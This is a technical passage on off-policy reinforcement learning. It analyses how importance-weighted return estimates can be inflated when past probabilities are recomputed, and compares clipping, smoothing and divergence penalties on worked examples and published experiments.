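where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change between situations. The guarantee is fairly weak. With 25 actions, it says nothing unless $dL$ is below 0.04. And if 50 similar patients are nearby, their weights should add up to about 50, but the theorem promises at most 1. It rules out dropping a group completely, not giving it far too little weight.

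The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. One simulated chemotherapy for brain tumours, with a decision every month for 30 months. The training and validation logs each covered 1,000 patients. The simulator made it possible to measure the true return of every learned policy. In the table, 0 is the score of random treatment and 100 is the score of the best policy found by learning directly in the simulator. The overestimate is the self-normalised estimate on the validation log minus the true score, averaged over five repetitions.

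| Method | True score | Overestimate on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 | −1.3 |
| Minimum probability under the old policy | 77.0 | 16.1 |
| Variance penalty only | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| BCQ, which learns to predict returns | 13.6 | 80.5 |
| PQL, a more cautious method of the same kind | 19.6 | 74.5 |

The overestimate didn't show up in the validation log for any of the other methods. These results are for a version in which the policy couldn't observe everything that affects the tumour. When the researchers gave the policy enough information to predict what would follow, PQL scored 100.0 and POELA 89.5, so POELA's restriction isn't always the best choice.

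They also trained policies on the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis, scoring 100 for each patient who survived 90 days and 0 for each who died. On test data, the estimated score was 92.3 for POELA, 90.2 for the minimum-probability method and 86.9 for the variance penalty alone. The clinicians' actual score was 81.1, so about 19 percent of the test patients died. In the training data, patients who died received only 2.8 percent of the total weight under POELA, and 0.1 and 0.3 percent under the other two methods. A better policy should give less weight to patients whose deaths were avoidable, but some deaths surely weren't, so weights this small suggest that all three policies gave too little weight to the sickest patients. The test scores are themselves self-normalised estimates with fitted past probabilities, so they can't show whether any of the policies would have saved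 lives.

These scores also depend on a rule that accepted only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation data. Without that rule, PQL had the highest test estimate, 96.3, with an effective sample size of 1.27. Other medical studies have the same problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a random policy tested on 500 patients had an effective sample size of 1.0, because one patient had almost 99 percent of the weight.

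Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, found an effective sample size of only 0.21 percent in the records of 44,894 stroke patients and therefore didn't rely on importance weighting. The learned policies' own value estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from a separate model fitted to evaluate them. Using the separate model, Rhee still found a small but statistically significant improvement over the physicians, of 0.0101. After Rhee removed from the rewards whatever the patients' condition on admission could predict, the improvement fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. Part of the apparent benefit had come from how sick the patients were, so correct past probabilities and a large log wouldn't have prevented the overestimate.

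### Telling the two failures apart

Propensity overfitting and the POLIS failure can both produce a return estimate higher than any policy could achieve, but new data and recorded probabilities affect them differently.

| | POLIS failure | Propensity overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that training exploits | The past probability, in the divisor | The future probability, in the numerator |
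| Data it needs | A frozen log of any size with nonzero rewards | A log too small to cover the policies the optimiser can choose |
| Estimate after restoring the recorded divisors | Becomes correct, apart from sampling error | Stays too high |
| Estimate on a large new log, with the same divisors as before | Stays wrong | Becomes correct, apart from sampling error |

In case C, restoring the recorded past probability helps, but new data don't, as the held-out example showed. In Swaminathan and Joachims's example, the divisors are already correct, so restoring them changes nothing, but new data would help. In a new log of 10,000 entries with $k = 100$, the old policy's random outputs would match the overfitted rule only about once in 100 entries, so the mean weight would be close to 1 and the estimated loss would rise from −100 to about −1.

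Both failures can affect the same estimate. If it is still suspiciously high when the weights are divided by the recorded probabilities, the inspector should next evaluate the policy on logged actions and rewards that were not used to train or choose it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, note that training may use the situations in the test log, but not the actions or outcomes. If the log is small, the inspector should also check the mean weight separately for each group of starting situations, because a policy that avoids the worst cases can pass an ordinary held-out test.

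## Limiting the weights and penalising distance from past behaviour

People who estimate returns from small logs often cap the largest weights or, as POLIS does, subtract a penalty when the new policy differs greatly from the old one. Both methods assume that the past probabilities are correct. If training can lower those probabilities, both methods can shrink the false gain, but they also hold back policies that have really improved, because real improvement raises the weights too.

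### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap $M$ with $M$, which adds bias but reduces variance. Swaminathan and Joachims use it because one tiny recorded probability can otherwise push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

With a cap of 2, the weight of each good entry in case C falls from 5 to 2, and the estimate falls from 2.5 to 1.0. In case B the weights of 1.8 are already under the cap, so the estimate stays at 0.9. An optimiser would still choose the false gain in case C. Lowering the cap to 1.8 or below only makes the two cases tie.

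The cap stops the inflation from growing, but it can also stop learning. In the earlier example where $p$ and $q$ moved freely, two gradient steps brought $q$ to 0.725 and $p$ to about 0.21. Their ratio was then 3.4, so far above the cap of 2 that small changes in either probability left the clipped estimate at 1.0. The gradient was therefore zero, and training ended with a true return of 0.725, although 1 was possible. With the recorded divisor of 0.5, the ratio would reach the cap only when $q$ reached 1.

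Swaminathan and Joachims suggest a cap of roughly the largest recorded probability divided by the smallest. If a program applied this rule to recomputed probabilities instead, the cap would loosen from 1 in case A to 9 in case C. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives a formula for the threshold that minimises the mean squared error of the estimate, and this threshold changes with the policy. Any such adaptive rule presumably needs recorded probabilities too.

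Another version sets a floor for the past probability. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) uses a floor of $1/\sqrt[4]{n}$ for a log of $n$ entries, which is 0.21 for 500 entries. With that floor, the estimate in case C would be 1.18. A floor of 0.5 would remove the false gain in this example completely, but it would also replace the correct divisor for every action whose true past probability was below 0.5.

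### Smoothed and pessimistic estimates

Several newer estimators reduce large weights gradually instead of cutting them off. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) compares a family of them, including implicit exploration, which adds a constant to the past probability, and exponential smoothing, which raises it to a power below 1. The paper's own method takes a logarithm of the weighted reward. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues, 2025) replaces each weight with a harmonic mean of that weight and 1, which can't exceed a chosen limit.

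The table applies these methods to the four-case log, with constants chosen for illustration. Half the entries are good, so each estimate is half the value in the second column. In the last column, $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ has fallen to 0.001.

| Method | Value of a good entry | A | B | C | D | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight | $q/p$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Cap of 2 | $\min(q/p,\,2)$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
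| Floor of 0.2 | $q/\max(p,\,0.2)$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Implicit exploration | $q/(p+0.25)$ | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Exponential smoothing | $q/p^{0.5}$ | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 7.9 |
| Harmonic mean | $1/(0.8\,p/q+0.2)$ | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | $2\log(1+0.5\,q/p)$ | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.25 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| True return | | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

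Case C scores higher than case B in every row except the last. With the cap, the harmonic mean and the logarithm, the estimate depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $p$. Where the estimate isn't flat, its slope in $p$ is $q/p$ times as steep as its slope in $q$, as it is without smoothing. These methods also give cases A and D the same score, whereas the methods that alter the divisor rank D below A. Implicit exploration can put B above C if its constant exceeds 0.4, but at 0.4 the estimate for case B has already fallen to 0.5, not much more than half the true return.

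When the past probabilities are right, smoothing is useful. Sakhi and colleagues want a pessimistic estimate, meaning one that the true return will exceed with high probability. In terms of rewards, they prove that for a log of $n$ independent entries and a policy chosen without using them, the true return is at least

$$\frac1n\sum_t \frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1+\eta\,w_t r_t\big)\;-\;\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta\, n}$$

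with probability at least $1-\delta$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets the amount of smoothing. The subtracted term is the same for every policy, so a program can compare a fixed set of policies by their smoothed estimates alone, with no separate variance calculation.

They tested this on 11 classification datasets, with 10 random seeds each, by choosing among four policies, including the existing one that had collected the data. The ordinary and self-normalised estimates sometimes selected a policy worse than the existing one. The pessimistic methods never did, and logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalisation. In a learning experiment with 200 scenarios, a version of the method achieved on average 36.8 percent of the possible improvement over the existing policy. The guarantee calculated from the log was 26.3 percent.

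The guarantee does not hold when the divisors have been altered. With a log of 10,000 entries in the same proportions as the four-case log, and $\eta = 1/\sqrt n = 0.01$ as in the paper's evaluation experiments, the smoothed estimate in case C is 2.44. The supposed 95 percent lower bound is 2.41, nearly five times the true return. More data makes this worse. Smoothing shrinks as the log grows, because sampling noise shrinks too, but the error in the divisors stays the same size. The floor of $1/\sqrt[4]{n}$ has the same weakness. With 10,000 entries it is 0.1, so it leaves case C's estimate at 2.5.

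POLIS retrains repeatedly as data arrive, which the 2024 learning method doesn't handle well. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) explains that the 2024 method's bound covers a single batch of data and doesn't allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives. The 2025 paper extends the method to successive batches.

### Penalising the variance

Capping a weight changes the estimate itself. A variance penalty leaves the estimate alone but prefers policies that the log can evaluate reliably. Swaminathan and Joachims call this counterfactual risk minimisation. In terms of rewards, it maximises

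$$\hat J \;-\; \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_t r_t)}{n}},$$

where the square root is the standard error of the estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (They also clip the weights.)

On the four-case log, this penalty can't separate a real gain from a false one. The weighted rewards are $q/p$ for good entries and zero for bad ones, so the estimate and its standard error are both proportional to $q/p$. For a log of $n$ entries in the same proportions, the objective is

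$$\frac{q}{2p}\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n-1}}\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{n-1}$, a larger ratio always scores better, so C beats B. If $\lambda$ is above $\sqrt{n-1}$, the best policy never takes the good action again. Swaminathan and Joachims warn about this avoidance even when the probabilities are recorded, because the return estimate for a policy that avoids every logged action has no variance.

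### Measuring the distance between policies

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, replace the sample variance with a distance between the two policies. Estimating the variance from the log adds more noise, whereas the distance comes directly from the probabilities. They use the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of

$$d(\pi\,\|\,b) \;=\; \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{b(a)} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}\big[w(a)^2\big] \;=\; 1+\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

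So $d$ is the average squared weight when the old policy $b$ supplies the data. It equals 1 if the policies are the same and rises as the weights become more uneven. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, $d$ is about 2.7 when their means are one standard deviation apart and about 55 when they are two apart.

With the recomputed past probability, $d$ is 1 in cases A and D, 1.64 in B and 2.78 in C. Metelli and colleagues define the effective sample size as $N/d$, which is $0.61N$ in case B and $0.36N$ in case C. The usual formula, applied to the logged weights, gave $0.61N$ in both cases. In a large log, the two sample sizes should agree if the divisors are correct, so a clear difference is another warning sign.

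Metelli and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true return} \;\ge\; \hat J \;-\; r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d}{\delta N}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Their algorithm, POIS, maximises this kind of lower bound instead of the estimate.

The proof assumes that the old distribution is fixed. For a log of 1,000 entries and 95 percent confidence, the bound is 0.36 in case A and 0.72 in case B, below the true returns of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. If training could change the divisor, the bound in case C would be 2.27. The penalty in that case is only 0.23 because it shrinks as the log grows.

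### The full POLIS objective

Liotet and colleagues follow the same approach, but the distributions on both sides of their divergence depend on the trainable parameters $\rho$. POLIS maximises

$$\mathcal L_\lambda(\rho) \;=\; \hat J(\rho)+\check J(\rho)-\lambda\sqrt{C_\gamma^2+C_\omega\,B(\rho)},$$

$$B(\rho) \;=\; \left(\sum_s \gamma^{\,s-T-1}\left[\sum_t \frac{\omega^{T-t}}{d\big(\nu_\rho(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\nu_\rho(\cdot\mid t)\big)}\right]^{-1/2}\right)^2.$$

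Here $s$ runs over the $\beta$ future steps and $t$ over the $\alpha$ past ones. The constant $C_\gamma$ is $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{\alpha-1}$, and $C_\omega$ is again the sum of the discounts $\omega^{T-t}$. Without discounting, both equal $\alpha$.

$B$ compares each future date with every past date. Because it adds up reciprocals, a future date that closely matches some past dates gets only a modest penalty, even if it differs greatly from the rest. If the hyper-policy for next Tuesday matched one past date in four exactly and had nothing in common with the others, the combined divergence would be 4, not infinity. The penalty therefore leaves some room for seasonal behaviour.

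The divergence between two mixtures of normal distributions has no simple formula, so POLIS uses an upper bound. Liotet and colleagues compared six bounds by training a toy hyper-policy, whose mean follows a sine wave, on the variance term alone. They wanted training to flatten the wave and chose a bound that did this well, so the preference for unchanging behaviour is deliberate.

### The objective on the four-case log

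Take four past steps, one future step and no discounting, and measure the past return by replay. The past return is then $p$. Both constants are 4, and since the past dates are all alike, $B$ is $d/4$. The objective becomes

$$\frac{q}{2p}+p-\lambda\sqrt{16+d}, \qquad d=\frac{q^2}{p}+\frac{(1-q)^2}{1-p}.$$

The table adds a fifth case, E, in which the good action becomes more likely on past and future dates together.

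| Case | $p$ | $q$ | $d$ | Estimate plus past return | Score, $\lambda=3$ | Score, $\lambda=6$ | Score, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | −11.37 | −23.74 | −40.23 |
| B: honest gain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.4 | −11.20 | −23.80 | −40.60 |
| C: false gain | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.78 | 2.6 | −10.40 | −23.40 | −40.73 |
| D: joint decline | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | −11.77 | −24.14 | −40.63 |
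| E: joint rise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | −10.97 | −23.34 | −39.83 |

No value of $\lambda$ makes case B, which improves only future behaviour, score higher than both other cases. Case B scores higher than case C only if $\lambda$ is above about 9, but once $\lambda$ is above about 5.2, case A, which leaves the policy unchanged, scores higher than case B.

The number 16 comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds each past reward's share of the average by 1 when that share is a quarter. Using the correct share would replace 16 with 1. The thresholds would fall to about 3.8 and 1.9, but the conflict would remain.

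Case E scores best once $\lambda$ is above about 5.7. It has the same sum of estimate and past return as case B, with no extra divergence. Its estimate is only 0.5, so all of its improvement over case A comes from the past-return term. E is an excellent result in this example because the rewards don't change and the policy will earn 0.9. Where conditions do change, the same pull towards past behaviour can limit the agent's improvement. If $p$ must stay at 0.5 and only future behaviour should improve, the objective with $\lambda=10$ is highest at a $q$ of about 0.60, although the best value is 1.

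### Very small past probabilities

On a frozen log, the penalty can't prevent the false gain altogether. As $p$ approaches zero with $q$ at 0.5, the estimate grows in proportion to $1/p$, but the penalty grows only in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$ because it uses the square root of $d$. With $\lambda=10$ and $p=0.0005$, the estimate is 500 and the penalty is 227, so the score is about 273, far above the −39.8 of case E.

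If rewards are no larger than 1, $\lambda = 10$ corresponds to 98 percent confidence, so the objective is supposed to be a lower bound on the sum of the future and past returns, which can't exceed 2 in this example. The bound fails because its proof assumes that the current hyper-policy produced the log.

A stronger penalty only lowers the $p$ at which the false gain overtakes case E, to about 0.01 when $\lambda$ is 10 and about 0.00003 when $\lambda$ is 100. The normal distributions in POLIS behave similarly. Suppose every reward is 1, the future distribution matches the one that produced the log, and the recomputed past mean has moved $\delta$ standard deviations away. The expected estimate for each future step is then $e^{\delta^2}$, while the penalty eventually grows only like $e^{\delta^2/2}$.

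A gradient method might never reach the false gain. Once $q$ has risen slightly from case A, the objective increases with $p$ if $\lambda$ is above about 2, so small steps lead towards the joint rise. With $\lambda=10$ and $q$ at 0.5, the score falls by about 1 as $p$ falls before climbing towards the false gain. A large step could jump over this dip, and a model whose past probabilities were already very low could start beyond it.

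### The POLIS experiments

Liotet and colleagues tested POLIS on two trading tasks and a dam task, over 500 steps each. They compared it with a stationary hyper-policy, the two versions of Prognosticator (Pro-OLS, the basic one, and Pro-WLS), and ONPG, which adapts using only the latest data.

The first trading task used daily euro–dollar rates, with three random seeds. With settings chosen on 2009–2012 data, POLIS did about as well as the stationary version in 2013–2016 and at least as well as the other methods. In 2017–2020 it beat only the stationary version. Choosing the settings on the two test periods brought it closer to the other methods, but that gives every method information it wouldn't have in practice.

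The second task replaced the real rate with a simulated one, in which each day's rate is 0.9 times the previous day's plus random noise. Over ten seeds, POLIS clearly earned more than all the other methods, and its results varied less. The process that generates the rates is the same every day, and the policy observes the current rate, so a good policy has little reason to depend on the date. POLIS's advantage over its stationary version is therefore hard to attribute to forecasting, although Liotet and colleagues present the task as a test of smooth change.

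In the dam task, the agent decides how much water to release each day and is penalised for flooding and for failing to meet demand. The table gives the mean return in thousands and the standard deviation over three seeds, for three inflow patterns.

| Method | Inflow 1 | Inflow 2 | Inflow 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLIS | −2.2 ± 0.2 | −1.5 ± 0.0 | −3.2 ± 0.2 |
| Stationary | −2.2 ± 0.1 | −1.5 ± 0.0 | −3.2 ± 0.2 |
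| ONPG | −5.1 ± 3.2 | −1.4 ± 0.2 | −4.1 ± 0.5 |
| Pro-OLS | −2.6 ± 0.4 | −5.2 ± 5.1 | −3.8 ± 0.7 |
| Pro-WLS | −5.5 ± 4.3 | −8.5 ± 9.7 | −8.4 ± 4.2 |

POLIS and the stationary version have the same means to the precision given. Liotet and colleagues take this as evidence that POLIS avoids unnecessary change, but their choice of penalty also helps to explain the match. With $\lambda=100$, 1,000 past steps and 50 future ones, raising $d$ from 1 to 2 on every date adds about 125 to the penalty. If the table's returns are totals over 500 days, POLIS loses about 220 in 50 days on the first inflow pattern. A change in behaviour that doubled $d$ would therefore be worthwhile only if it cut the estimated losses by more than half.

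For currency trading, both ways of choosing the settings led to $\lambda=10$, the smallest value tried. The value selected for the dam, 100, was the largest tried, so better values may lie outside the ranges. The search for the dam included $\lambda=0$, but the paper doesn't report the result. In further runs on the simulated rate, looking fewer steps ahead generally raised both the return and its variability, while the effect of $\lambda$ was less clear.

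### A test of the past-return term

None of these experiments removes the past return from POLIS. Comparing POLIS with the stationary version doesn't show the effect of removing it, because the stationary version trains on the past return alone.

The simulated exchange rate would suit a proper test, because a researcher can generate as many futures as needed from the same starting point. The researcher would train POLIS with and without the past-return term, and with and without the variance penalty. Each of these four versions would be run with three ways of calculating $\hat J$: original draws with recomputed divisors, original draws with recorded divisors, and fresh replays. Every run should use the same logs, the same few values of $\lambda$ and the same seeds, ideally many more than ten, and the researcher should report all the results.

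After every round of training, the program would save four numbers: the estimate it maximised, the same estimate with recorded divisors, the replayed past return, and the average return over many simulated futures. If removing the past-return term inflated the estimate only when the divisors were recomputed on the original draws, the term would be preventing the false gain. If removing it reduced the future return equally under all three calculations, the term would be helping in some other way, perhaps by limiting ordinary forgetting. If removing it made no difference anywhere, the published version probably never had the problem, or the variance penalty was enough.

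### Later work by the same group

Metelli, one of the POLIS researchers, has since worked on other ways to reuse old data in which training can't change the divisor. The harmonic-mean method needs only each trajectory's probability under the policy that produced it. Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues chose it partly because the balance heuristic has a bias that recording the past probabilities doesn't remove.

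The balance heuristic is biased when a later policy depends on earlier data. Suppose the first policy takes a good action, worth 1, half the time and a bad action, worth 0, the other half. If its single draw is good, the second policy takes the good action with probability 0.9. If the draw is bad, that probability stays at 0.5. We use one draw from each policy to estimate the return of a policy that takes the good action half the time. The true return is 0.5, but the balance heuristic gives 0.46 on average. A good first draw makes the good action more likely under the second policy, which enlarges the divisor and shrinks the draw's weight. Weighting each draw using only the probability under the policy that produced it gives 0.5 on average, but those weights can be much larger. The harmonic mean limits the weights and avoids this bias, but introduces a small bias of its own that is easier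 to control.

In *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues (2026) tested data reuse in PPO on simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. One version divides the current policy's probability of each action by the recorded probability. The other uses the balance heuristic, which divides by a mixture of the saved policies' probabilities. It calculates this mixture once per round of data collection, so the divisors stay fixed while the policy trains. Both versions then limit the resulting ratio with PPO's clipping.

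Reusing a moderate amount of old data improved scores. On a walking task, ordinary PPO scored 2,430. With data from the last four rounds, the version with recorded probabilities scored 3,740 and the mixture version 3,230. Training four times as long on only the newest data cut the score to 682, so the improvement must have come from the extra data. On a hopping task, reusing two rounds raised the score from 2,530 to about 3,200, but reusing eight lowered it to about 2,100. With eight rounds, the drop did not occur when larger batches kept the number of updates the same as in ordinary PPO.

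Neither divisor was consistently better. When the divisor was the recorded probability, PPO's limit excluded more of the older data as the policies drifted apart. The mixture kept more of that data but could exclude new data as early as the first update. If the newest policy takes an action with probability 0.6 and three older ones take it with probability 0.2, the mixture is 0.3 and the ratio is already 2, above PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2. The paper's bounds also contain terms for the distance between the policies in the window. Training the new policy can't reduce these terms, because the older policies have already acted, so the paper recommends reusing data only from policies that are close together.
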